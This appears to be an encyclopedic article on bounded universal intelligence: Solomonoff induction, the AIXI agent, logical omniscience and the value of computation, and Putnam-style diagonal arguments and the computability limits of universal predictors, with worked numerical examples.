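# Bounded universal intelligence: general agents with limited computation

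## Solomonoff induction and the AIXI agent

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting the next item of a sequence without knowing in advance what kind of process produces it. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends it from prediction to action by defining an agent that collects reward in an environment it initially knows nothing about. Both are called universal because they cover every process that a computer program could generate. Both also assume a machine with unlimited time and memory. Research on bounded universal intelligence tries to keep as much of that generality as possible on a machine with limited computation. Much of this work starts from the two unbounded definitions and changes a term in them.

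### Programs as hypotheses

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that forecasting the weather, continuing a number series and sorting pictures into classes all reduce to estimating the probability of each possible next symbol from the symbols so far. They discuss two old maxims for doing this, Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations and William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, followed both by treating each computer program as a hypothesis and giving it a prior probability that falls with its length.

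Making this exact requires a fixed model of a computer. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite set of rules and unlimited tape to write on. The monotone machine is a variety suited to prediction. It reads its program one bit at a time without going back, and it cannot erase the bits it outputs. A universal Turing machine $U$ can imitate every other machine. For each machine $V$, there is a finite string of bits that, when placed at the front of the input, makes $U$ process the rest exactly as $V$ would.

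The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the universal machine $U$ print $x$. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Replacing $U$ with another universal machine changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$. The definition extends to other objects, such as a probability distribution $\mu$, for which $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$.

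Now feed $U$ with fair coin flips in place of a program. The universal distribution $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$. Any particular program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ turns up at the front of the random input with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $x*$ stands for any output that begins with $x$. The sum takes in only minimal programs, meaning those that no longer print $x$ once their last bit is gone; otherwise a program and its own extensions would count twice. The probability that bit $b$ comes next is the ratio $M(xb)/M(x)$. This is ordinary Bayesian updating. Programs whose output contradicts the data drop out, and the survivors keep their relative weights.

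$M$ differs from an ordinary probability distribution in that $M(x0)+M(x1)$ can be smaller than $M(x)$, because some programs print $x$ and then run forever without printing anything more. A function that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why the theory uses semimeasures. No algorithm can list exactly the computable probability distributions, so Leonid Levin, who gave Solomonoff's idea its rigorous form around 1970, widened the class to all semimeasures that an algorithm can approximate from below. An algorithm can list this wider class, which includes $M$.

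Random processes need no separate treatment, because a program can simulate a biased coin by continually reading random input bits and turning them into biased output. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that $M$ agrees up to a constant factor with the mixture $\xi(x)=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$ over all semimeasures $\nu$ in Levin's class, including probabilistic ones.

### Three programs and five bits of data

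On a toy machine, only three programs print anything, and they are 3, 5 and 8 bits long. The data arrive as 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.

| Program | Length | Output | Prior weight | Share after 111 | Share after 1110 | Share after 11100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 11111111… | 32/256 | 32/41 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 bits | 11101110… | 8/256 | 8/41 | 8/9 | 0 |
| C | 8 bits | 11100000… | 1/256 | 1/41 | 1/9 | 1 |

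The weights add up to 41/256. The machine outputs nothing on the other 215/256 of random inputs, so the output probabilities sum to less than 1, as a semimeasure allows. After 111 all three programs still fit, and the probability that the next bit is 1 equals A's share, 32/41 or about 0.78. The next bit is 0, which rules out A. The weights of B and C are still in the ratio 8 to 1, so the probability of a 1 is now 8/9. A second 0 rules out B, leaving only C.

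The usual measure of prediction error is log loss, which is $-\log_2 p$ bits for a symbol to which the predictor gave probability $p$. The loss is 0 bits for certainty, 1 bit for even odds, and about 10 bits for one chance in a thousand. The toy predictor loses 2.64 bits on the first symbol (probability 41/256), none on the next two, 2.19 bits on the first 0 and 3.17 bits on the second. The total is 8 bits, the length of program C, and the predictor loses nothing after that.

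### Dominance and the regret bound

That the total equals the length of the right program is no accident of the numbers. Let $\mu$ be any computable distribution, and let $p$ be the shortest string that makes $U$ imitate a machine which turns coin flips into samples from $\mu$. Random input begins with $p$ with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$. When it does, the rest of the input drives the imitation, and the output begins with $x$ with probability $\mu(x)$. Other inputs can only add to the total. Since $\ell(p)$ is the complexity of $\mu$, up to a constant that depends on the coding,

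$$M(x)\;\ge\;2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)\quad\text{for every }x.$$

This property is dominance: $M$ never gives a string less than a fixed fraction of the probability that $\mu$ gives it. The regret bound follows in one line. Log losses add up along a sequence to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the regret of $M$ against $\mu$, its extra loss on the same data, is

$$-\log_2 M(x)-\bigl(-\log_2\mu(x)\bigr)=\log_2\frac{\mu(x)}{M(x)}\;\le\;K(\mu).$$

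*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) derives the bound in this form, with the length of the imitation string on the right-hand side. The bound holds for every individual sequence, not just on average, and does not require $\mu$ to be the true source of the data. If a rival predictor's program takes 10,000 bits, $M$'s total loss exceeds the rival's by at most 10,000 bits, however long the sequence. Over a million symbols, that is at most 0.01 bits per symbol. The rival can still predict better than $M$. For example, on a sequence of zeros, a machine that prints only zeros has no loss, while $M$ has a small loss.

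Other priors can do little better, according to Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007). If a short program can approximate another set of prior weights from below, those weights improve the bound by at most an additive constant. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves a related theorem for a version of Solomonoff induction that is given some information in advance. Its regret against any predictor is at most the algorithmic information that the predictor shares with the data, so a predictor can outperform it only to the extent that information about the data was built into that predictor.

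When $\mu$ really is the source, dominance also gives convergence. Write $h_t$ for the squared Hellinger distance (a standard measure of the gap between two distributions) between the predictions of $M$ and of $\mu$ at step $t$. Then, up to an additive constant,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}[h_t]\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

The terms of an infinite sum must go to zero if the sum is finite, so the predictions of $M$ approach the true ones with probability 1. Suppose the data are the digits of π and the shortest program that prints them is 500 bits long. If we take 1 minus the probability $M$ gives the correct digit at each step, and add this up over all the digits, the total is at most about 347.

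Hutter shows what is new in Solomonoff induction by comparing it with Pierre-Simon Laplace's older rule of succession. Suppose all $n$ ravens observed so far have been black. Laplace's rule starts from a uniform prior over the proportion of black ravens and gives probability $(n+1)/(n+k+1)$ to the next $k$ all being black. After 999 black ravens, the chance that the next thousand are all black is only one half, and the hypothesis that all ravens are black keeps probability zero no matter how many black ravens are observed. Solomonoff's $M$ gives positive weight to the program that prints "black" forever, and that program's share of the total weight grows towards 1 as black ravens accumulate.

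The bounds limit the total error but not when errors occur. Hutter shows that after $n$ ones in a row, the probability of a zero under $M$ is about $2^{-K(n)}$. This is tiny for most $n$ but larger when $n$ has a short description, so a break in the pattern is more probable at position $2^{20}$ than at a nearby position with no short description. The bound on total error can also be loose. If every observation is the same picture, and the picture has a complexity of a million bits, the bound allows on the order of a million errors. A finer result replaces $K(\mu)$ with the complexity of $\mu$ given the data already seen, plus a small term for the length of those data. After a single picture, this bound allows only a handful of further errors.

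### From prediction to action

An agent's problem needs a further definition because its actions change what happens next, whereas a predictor's guesses don't affect the sequence. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) remarked that unlimited computation would make optimal chess trivial but not driving a car, because even defining the driving problem is a challenge. He proposed AIXI as a definition of the agent's problem.

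The agent and environment take turns. In cycle $k$, the agent performs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept $e_k$ consisting of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. A policy maps the history $a_1e_1\ldots a_{k-1}e_{k-1}$ to the next action. An environment maps the history and the new action to the next percept, either deterministically or probabilistically. The agent's task is to maximize its total reward up to a final cycle $m$, so it must consider more than the next reward. For example, if the environment is a series of chess games that gives a reward of 1 for each win and nothing during play, an agent that looks only one move ahead has no reason to prefer one opening over another.

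If the environment were known, the best action would follow from working through the possible futures. AIXI puts the universal distribution in place of the unknown environment. Let $q$ range over programs that read the agent's actions and print percepts. In cycle $k$ AIXI performs

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\bigl(r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

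where $a_{1:m}$ and $e_{1:m}$ stand for all actions and percepts from cycle 1 to cycle $m$.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The innermost sum is $M$ again, with actions as an extra input. It adds up the weights of all programs that would have produced the actual past and would go on to produce one particular imagined future. This total is multiplied by the reward in that future. The formula then averages over the last percept, which the agent does not control, and takes the maximum over the last action, which it does. It repeats these two steps back to the present. Because each maximum stands to the right of the sums over earlier percepts, a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then. If all the maxima came first, the formula would select a fixed list of actions for the agent to carry out regardless of what it saw. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines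 AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment.

A small case shows what the alternation achieves. Suppose two environment programs fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5, so that their shares are 0.8 and 0.2. There are two buttons. The left one pays 0.4 under both programs. The right one pays nothing under the shorter program and 1 under the longer. With one cycle left, the left button is better, by 0.4 to 0.2. With $m$ cycles left, an agent can press right once and then keep to whichever button has turned out better, and the expected total is

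$$0.2\,m+0.8\times0.4\,(m-1)=0.52\,m-0.32$$

against $0.4\,m$ for always pressing left. With two cycles left, pressing left still wins, 0.80 to 0.72. With three, the experiment wins, 1.24 to 1.20. No separate rule tells the agent to explore. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe the same effect in general terms: AIXI explores where the information is likely to pay for itself, and stops once it is certain enough.

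The formula has two substantial free choices, the machine $U$ and the lifetime $m$. A discounting scheme, which gives later rewards less weight, can replace $m$.

### What is proved for AIXI

AIXI is defined so that no policy has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with the universal weights. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and note that it does not mean AIXI earns the highest reward in each single environment. As in Solomonoff induction, the universal mixture's predictions approach the true ones, but the convergence theorem guarantees this only along the history that the agent's own actions produce, not for actions it never tries.

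Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves two further properties for any agent that maximises expected reward under a weighted mixture of environments. One is Pareto optimality, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in one. A policy's expected reward under the mixture is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in the individual environments, and all the weights are positive. A policy that was nowhere worse and somewhere better would therefore have a larger sum than the agent's, which is impossible because the agent's policy maximises that sum. By the same argument, if another policy earns $d$ less expected reward in just one environment, its gain in any other is at most $d$ times the ratio of the first environment's weight to the second's. Under universal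 weights this ratio is 1,024 when the second environment is 10 bits more complex, so the bound is much looser for gains in complex environments than in simple ones.

The other property, self-optimisation, concerns learning. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if, as the lifetime grows, its average reward per cycle approaches the best achievable average in every environment in the class. Hutter proves that if any such policy exists for a class, the mixture agent for that class is also self-optimising. Such policies exist for bandit problems (repeated choices among slot machines with unknown odds) and for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which, roughly, no mistake is permanent.

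No policy is self-optimizing for the class of all computable environments, and Hutter's counterexample needs only two of them. In the first environment, an initial action of 1 leads to reward 1 forever and an initial action of 0 leads to reward 0 forever. In the second, the rewards are reversed. The agent cannot know which environment it is in before it acts, so any fixed first action leads to reward 0 forever in one of them.

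A bound in terms of $K(\mu)$ alone cannot replace the regret bound either, unless it is too large to be useful. Suppose one action out of $N$ earns reward and the others earn nothing. Describing this environment takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, but for any order in which a policy tries the actions, there is an environment of this kind in which it fails $N-1$ times first. At 20 bits of complexity, that is about a million failures, whereas a predictor would lose about 20 bits. The agent does worse because each failure rules out only one action, while a predictor is shown the right symbol after every wrong guess. Hutter expected the stronger thesis to hold, that AIXI is universally optimal in how fast it learns to solve problems, but he did not state it as a theorem.

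### Where the computation is hidden

The AIXI formula fits on one line because two of its parts stand for enormous calculations. One part, the row of alternating maxima and sums, describes a tree. With $A$ possible actions, $E$ possible percepts and $h$ cycles to go, the tree has $(AE)^h$ end points. Two actions, four percepts and twenty cycles give about $10^{18}$. Hutter had in mind an agent with something like video for input, which exchanges about $2^{16}$ bits with its environment per cycle for $2^{32}$ cycles. Its tree has around $2^{2^{48}}$ end points. Because the tree is finite, a machine with enough time could finish the search if the environment were known and computable.

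The sum over programs, which Solomonoff's predictor also contains, is a bigger obstacle to computation. It has infinitely many terms, and no algorithm can tell in general whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will, so neither $M$ nor AIXI is computable. One can approach $M(x)$ from below by running more programs for longer, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI cannot be approximated even in this one-sided way.

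Neither definition includes running time. A program's weight depends only on its length, and ten more bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. A program that takes $10^{100}$ steps to print the next bit therefore has the same weight as a program of equal length that takes ten.

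## The problem of logical omniscience

A short program could print the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π, given enough time. If all we know about the digit is that it is odd, then, as MacFie (2017) remarks in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, it feels natural to give 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 a probability of one fifth each. This is logical uncertainty, the uncertainty about a statement that remains until someone carries out a proof or computation that would settle it. Ordinary probability theory does not allow it, because an agent whose beliefs obey the axioms of probability is certain of every logical truth and of every consequence of what it believes. This property is called logical omniscience. Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI have it in an extreme form, because their definitions ignore the computation needed to run a program.

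The American statistician Leonard Savage pointed out this problem in his own theory in 1967. He took a person's probabilities to be the odds at which they would bet. To comply fully with the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking responded to Savage's example in the same year, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*.

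### Why the axioms force certainty

Beliefs are coherent if they satisfy the axioms of probability. For sentences, the axioms are that no sentence has a negative probability, a logical truth has probability 1, and if two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

The second axiom contains half of logical omniscience, and it is usually defended with an argument about betting. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) defines coherent beliefs as those for which no series of bets at the agent's own odds loses money in every possible state of the world. Suppose an agent gives a logical truth probability 0.9. It will sell a ticket for 0.9 that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The sentence is true in every possible state, so the agent always loses 0.1.

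The other half follows from the third axiom. Let $\varphi$ entail $\psi$. Whenever $\psi$ is true, either $\varphi$ is true as well or $\psi$ is true without it, and these cases exclude each other, so

$$P(\psi)=P(\varphi)+P(\psi\wedge\neg\varphi)\;\ge\;P(\varphi).$$

If $P(\varphi)=1$, then $P(\psi)=1$. A completed computation of the digit amounts to a proof of its value from finitely many axioms of arithmetic. An agent that is certain of each of those axioms must be certain of all of them together, and therefore of the digit, regardless of how long the proof is.

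### What coherence costs

An agent might settle for coherence among the few sentences it has opinions about. Suppose it gives probability 0.6 to $A$, 0.7 to $B$ and 0.2 to both being true. Then $A$ without $B$ must have probability 0.4, and $B$ without $A$ 0.5. Adding the 0.2 for both gives 1.1, so the beliefs are incoherent. A bookmaker can sell the agent tickets on $A$ and on $B$ and buy a ticket on both from it, collecting a net 1.1 and never paying out more than a net 1.

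Checking whether a longer list of beliefs is coherent means looking for a weight for each combination of truth values of the basic statements. The weights must be zero or more and add up to 1, and the weights of the combinations that make a given sentence true must add up to the probability the agent gave that sentence. Computer scientists call this problem probabilistic satisfiability. Two basic statements have four combinations of truth values, and fifty have about $10^{15}$. If $k$ beliefs are coherent, some solution gives nonzero weight to at most $k+1$ combinations, so anyone who receives such a solution can verify it quickly. Finding one is at least as hard as the satisfiability problem, the original example of an NP-complete problem, which asks whether a set of sentences can all be true together. That is the special case in which all the stated probabilities are 1.

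George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that probabilistic satisfiability is also NP-complete. If it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, then so can every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether it can is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

An agent built to have coherent beliefs can still need a great deal of computation to report them. For example, it could treat every basic statement as an independent toss of a fair coin, which is coherent. But to report its probability for a complicated sentence, it would have to count the combinations of truth values that make the sentence true, and even checking whether one exists is the satisfiability problem again.

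*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for extending beliefs about finitely many sentences to a suitable probability over all sentences, and proves that probabilities meeting its criteria exist. But even with unlimited time, no program can compute a coherent probability for every sentence of arithmetic, including those that quantify over all numbers, while holding the standard axioms certain. If one could, we could go through the sentences in order and add each sentence or its negation to a growing theory, always choosing one that keeps the theory's probability above zero; at least one of the two always will. This would give us an algorithm that decides every arithmetical sentence without contradicting itself or the axioms, which J. Barkley Rosser's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

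### Attempts to weaken the requirement

Hacking changed the meaning of "possible" in the phrase "every possible state of the world" from logically possible to possible as far as the person can tell, since a person may know some premises without having drawn the conclusion. Accepting a bet that is sure to lose then shows that an agent is irrational only if the agent is in a position to see that it will lose. A gambler who has not computed a digit of π can therefore rationally give each of the ten values probability 0.1. However, the rule constrains an agent only as far as it has already reasoned, so the agent with 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 above is blameless until it notices the conflict.

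The British statistician I. J. Good let probabilities change through thought alone, and called such probabilities evolving or dynamic. In chess, for example, the rules fix the result of any position under perfect play, yet a player's estimate of the chances changes with every line the player works out. Garber objected that a model of this kind puts too few constraints on how beliefs should change. Under the model, an agent that discovers that a hypothesis $h$ entails the evidence $e$ must set the probability of $e$ given $h$ to 1 and restore coherence. The agent can always do this in a way that raises the probability of $h$, or in a way that lowers it.

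Garber was interested in a puzzle about scientific evidence that the philosopher Clark Glymour had raised. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity from an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. If the evidence $e$ is already certain, then $P(h\mid e)=P(h)$ for any hypothesis $h$, so the anomaly could not have raised anyone's confidence in the theory. Garber answered that the new information in 1915 was the logical relation between the theory and the anomaly. A logically omniscient agent would have known that relation as soon as it considered the theory. On this account, assuming omniscience distorts the theory of how people learn from observations, not just of how they reason about mathematics. Garber also thought it absurd to call someone irrational for not knowing the first prime above a million while excusing ignorance of how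 many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

Garber's solution gives the sentence "$h$ entails $e$" its own probability, so the agent can update on it in the ordinary way. Suppose a physicist gives $h$ probability 0.2, and expects the entailment to hold with probability 0.8 if $h$ is true and 0.3 if it is false. The entailment then has probability $0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.3=0.4$, and proving it raises the probability of $h$ from 0.2 to $0.16/0.4=0.4$. If the 0.8 and 0.3 were swapped, the proof would lower the probability of $h$, so the construction allows old evidence to confirm a theory but does not explain why it should. Garber's agent must also still recognise every truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not", so the satisfiability problem remains.

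Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017) that no approach of this type can solve the problem of old evidence, and that classical Bayesian theory has a straightforward solution. If Howson is right, Einstein's argument gives no reason to relax omniscience, but Savage's bet still does, because it involves no evidence. The logician Haim Gaifman addressed Savage's case directly in 2004 by making coherence relative to the agent's resources. The agent assigns probabilities to a limited stock of sentences, and those probabilities need to respect only the deductions it can make.

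### Coherence as an ideal

Another response is to accept that nobody is coherent but deny that this counts against the theory. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* discusses Jennifer Carr's defence of this position. Any theory of rationality for limited agents has to decide which limits count as excuses. Small memories and slow processing usually do, while implicit bias and unreliable rules of thumb usually do not. Carr argues that only convention separates the two groups. David Thorstad replies that an agent's cognitive architecture separates them. The architecture includes the fixed capacity of working memory but not its current contents. Thorstad accepts that what is rational therefore varies with a person's abilities.

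Lopez-Wild finds the pure ideal of coherence too coarse, because careful planners and people who run their lives by horoscopes both fall short of it, and it offers neither any advice. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, since one can measure how far different sets of beliefs are from coherence and prefer the closest. But measuring that distance runs into the same computational difficulties.

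Lopez-Wild's proposal lies between the two. It requires an agent's beliefs to be a computable probability function, and drops any norm that no computable agent could satisfy. The main theorem concerns infinite lists of mutually exclusive events, such as the possible outcomes of a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. Some philosophers allow such a lottery, in which each ticket has probability 0 but some ticket is certain to win. The probabilities then add up correctly for any finite number of tickets, but not for all of them together. Lopez-Wild proves that, on a broad class of spaces, no computable probability function behaves like this, and concludes that bounded agents should have beliefs that add up over infinite lists too.

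Lopez-Wild's proposal deliberately ignores limits on time and memory, so it can only partly address the problem of omniscience. Coherence over the whole of arithmetic is no longer required, because no program can achieve it. But a program can compute the remote digit of π, so the gambler who has not computed it has no excuse under this standard.

### The value of computing before betting

The gambler needs a way to compare the cost of a computation with its benefit. Suppose a ticket costs 0.6 and pays 1 if a certain binary digit of π, which nobody has computed, is 1. An agent that gives this probability 0.5 expects to lose 0.1 by buying, so it declines. If it computes the digit first, then half the time it will find a 1, buy the ticket and gain 0.4. The rest of the time it will keep its money. The expected gain is 0.2, so the agent should be willing to pay up to that much for the computation.

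For a probability $p$ and a ticket price $c$, the same reasoning gives the value of the computation as

$$V=p\,(1-c)-\max(p-c,\,0)=\min\bigl(p\,(1-c),\;c\,(1-p)\bigr).$$

With $c=0.6$, this comes to:

| Probability of a 1 | Gain without computing | Expected gain if computing is free | Value of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
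| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The value is highest where the agent is indifferent about buying. It is zero in the top and bottom rows, the only rows that can describe a logically omniscient agent. Such an agent buys or declines correctly at once, so it would gain nothing by computing first. The standard theory can handle this one bet by treating the digit as the toss of a hidden coin, but that treatment becomes incoherent once the agent's beliefs include the axioms of arithmetic, from which the digit follows.

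An imperfect shortcut can also be valuable. If it gives the right digit 80 percent of the time, whichever value the digit has, its answer of 1 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8. Buying the ticket then gains 0.2 on average, and since the shortcut answers 1 half the time, it is worth 0.1. A shortcut that is right only 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, because its answer of 1 raises the probability only to 0.6, the price of the ticket. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it whenever the information has some chance of changing the choice. The same calculation applies to computations if the agent has sensible probabilities for their results.

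It is hard to say what makes such a probability sensible. Kurt Gödel gave the example that for every $n$, at least one digit of π between the $n$th and the $n^2$th is not zero. He held that the probability of this statement approaches 1 as one verifies it for larger $n$. The logician George Boolos asked how anyone would calculate that probability, and at which $n$ it would pass 0.999.

MacFie, who cites this exchange, argues that no standard can apply to a single question, because the best possible answer is the truth, and a program could contain it from the start. A fair standard has to score a procedure over a whole class of questions. Scoring by the worst case doesn't work, because always assigning probability one half is then optimal unless the problem can be solved exactly. MacFie therefore proposes averaging the score over the questions that come up, and comparing only procedures that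 stay within a fixed limit on computation. This excludes Solomonoff's prior as a model of mathematical reasoning, because it is uncomputable and so cannot be the right trade-off between quality and computation.

Deciding whether a computation is worth the resources it uses also takes computation, and so does deciding whether to make that decision. MacFie avoids this infinite regress by having an outside analyst with unlimited resources do the evaluation, much as a designer might choose an agent's program once, in advance.

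### Why AIXI never needs a calculator

Universal agents are logically omniscient about their hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and its formula uses what each program would print in response to every possible sequence of actions. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare such an agent to a video-game player who can hold every possible game in mind. The player may be unsure which game this is, but always knows how a given deterministic game would respond to a button press.

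Suppose AIXI is offered the ticket, and two programs fit its history. Under the first, which has a share of 0.9, the ticket pays according to the digit of π, which is 1, so it pays. Under the second, which has a share of 0.1, the ticket pays nothing. AIXI gives the ticket probability 0.9 of paying, and its only uncertainty is which program is running. If both programs make a calculator in the room display the correct digit, reading the display does not change that probability. If the programs produce different displays, reading the display can help AIXI tell them apart, but only as any other observation might.

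AIXI's choice of actions involves the same hidden work. For example, a lock might display a 600-digit number and open when someone types in its two prime factors. Once the lock's program has nearly all the weight, AIXI types in the factors at the first opportunity, because its formula takes a maximum over every sequence of keystrokes and the program determines which of them opens the lock. A real agent would have to compute the factors, and might look for a faster computer first.

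In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) concludes that AIXI never has to consider how to use limited cognitive resources, or whether to use external computation such as a calculator or scratchpad. Wyeth credits the point to Demski, who called it the scratchpad problem. Wyeth had first tried to design an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a bounded reasoner, but gave up because an agent with AIXI's computing power leaves the bounded reasoner nothing interesting to do. Wyeth now doubts that the theory of AIXI can address bounded rationality directly, though studying approximations to AIXI may.

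Researchers disagree about how much of the problem an approximation of AIXI inherits. Nate Soares devised a game in which an agent may take one prize from a box, or take all ten by cracking the box open, which requires reversing a hash (a function that is easy to compute and very hard to undo). The prizes are destroyed if a thermometer detects too much heat from the agent's computing. Soares argued that AIXI is not equipped for this game because it does not understand itself as something that hardware computes. Wyeth replies that an approximation which controls the computations on its hardware will learn their effects, including heat. The test is unfair to an approximation without this control, though it can still predict that it will heat up if it has experience of similar situations.

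To decide, the gambler must know that computation uses resources and also estimate what an unfinished computation is likely to show. That estimate requires probabilities that a coherent agent cannot have. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to all arithmetical statements and refines them over time. Three years later, *Embedded Agency* still listed combining logic and probability among its open problems.

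## Why no predictor can be universal within its own limits

An argument that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that no predictor with limited computation can do nearly as well as every other predictor within the same limit. Solomonoff's guarantee therefore can't be made practical by putting the same limit on his predictor and the predictors it is compared with.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

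Putnam criticised the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. As Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument, such a rule should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern. Putnam proved that these two requirements conflict.

Take any computable predictor $p$, and let $p(1\mid x)$ be the probability it gives to a 1 after the string $x$. Now build a sequence $z$ bit by bit:

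$$z_{t+1}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } p(1\mid z_{1:t})>\tfrac12\\[2pt] 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At every step, $p$ assigns probability at most one half to the next bit of $z$, so its log loss on the first $n$ symbols is at least $n$ bits. A program can compute $z$ by running $p$ and comparing the result with one half. A predictor that contains this program predicts $z$ with certainty and has zero loss. The regret of $p$ relative to this predictor therefore grows without limit, and the predictions of $p$ never converge to the right ones.

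Laplace's rule of succession is easy to defeat. With no data it gives a 1 probability 1/2, so $z$ begins with 1. It then gives another 1 probability 2/3, so the next bit is 0. The counts are now level and the cycle repeats, which makes $z$ the sequence 101010…. After six bits the rule has lost 7.13 bits, while a predictor that always gives even odds has lost 6. Averaging the rule with a predictor that always predicts 101010… gives a predictor that loses at most one bit on that sequence. But the average is also computable, so it has its own adversarial sequence.

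*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) extends the argument to predictors whose probabilities a program can't compute exactly but can approximate to any chosen precision. The program for $z$ picks whichever bit has the smaller estimated probability. If the estimates are accurate to within 0.1, the predictor gives that bit a probability of at most 0.6 and loses at least 0.74 bits on each bit of $z$.

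The universal distribution $M$ avoids this limit only because it is not computable, which *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves by the same construction. If $M$ were computable, some program, say of 1,000 bits, would print its adversarial sequence. By dominance, $M$ would have to assign every beginning of that sequence a probability of at least about $2^{-1000}$. But the construction makes this probability at least halve with each symbol, so it would soon fall below any such bound.

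### The argument with a clock

The same construction works when the limit is on the number of steps. Suppose a predictor takes $T(n)$ steps in total to process the first $n$ symbols. The program for $z$ runs the predictor on the bits written so far, makes one comparison and writes the next bit, so it takes about $T(n)$ steps plus a small fixed number per symbol. A predictor that uses time $T$ therefore has unbounded regret on a sequence that takes roughly time $T$ to compute. In particular, no polynomial-time predictor is universal for the sequences computable in polynomial time. Such sequences also give lower bounds on the running time of speed priors, which give less weight to slow programs.

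A predictor that runs longer than a given time limit can learn to predict every sequence that programs can generate within that limit. Suppose the limit is $n^2$ steps for the $n$th symbol. The predictor can go through a list of programs, start running the $i$th one at symbol $i$, and stop any that exceed the limit. At symbol $n$ it is running up to $n$ programs, which takes about $n^3$ steps. It can cut this to about $n^2\log n$ by waiting until symbol $2^i$ to start the $i$th program, but it may then lose $2^i$ bits before it starts that program. For the twentieth program, this is about a million bits. The predictor always needs some extra running time, because if it finished within $n^2$ steps with a few to spare, one of these programs could generate its adversarial sequence.

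### How far from computable the ideals are

A function is limit-computable if an algorithm can produce a series of guesses that converges to its value, even with no guarantee of how close the current guess is. An approximation from below is more informative because its guesses never decrease, so each one is a lower bound on the value. Still harder functions require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops. A program with this device can compute every limit-computable function to any precision. Adding oracles for programs that themselves use oracles gives the levels of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks functions by how uncomputable they are.

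*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places several versions of the agent on this scale. The table combines its results with those for $M$. An asterisk marks impossibility results proved only for particular universal machines.

| Ideal | An algorithm can approach it | No algorithm can |
|---|---|---|
| $M(x)$ | from below | compute it |
| The prediction $M(b\mid x)$ | in the limit | approach it from below or from above |
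| $M$ without programs whose output breaks off | in the limit, with a halting oracle | approach it in the limit unaided* |
| AIXI, finite lifetime | in the limit, with a halting oracle | compute it |
| AIXI to within ε of optimal, finite lifetime | in the limit | compute it* |
| AIXI to within ε of optimal, infinite lifetime, original definition | in the limit, with a halting oracle | approach it in the limit unaided* |
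| The same with a revised definition of value | in the limit | compute it* |

Predictions are harder to compute than $M$ because they are ratios. Suppose a search has found programs with a total weight of 0.010 whose outputs begin with $x$, and those with a weight of 0.008 continue with a 1. The estimated probability of a 1 is 0.8. If the search then finds a program of weight 0.010 that continues with a 0, the estimate drops to 0.4. Another program of the same weight that continues with a 1 raises it to 0.6.

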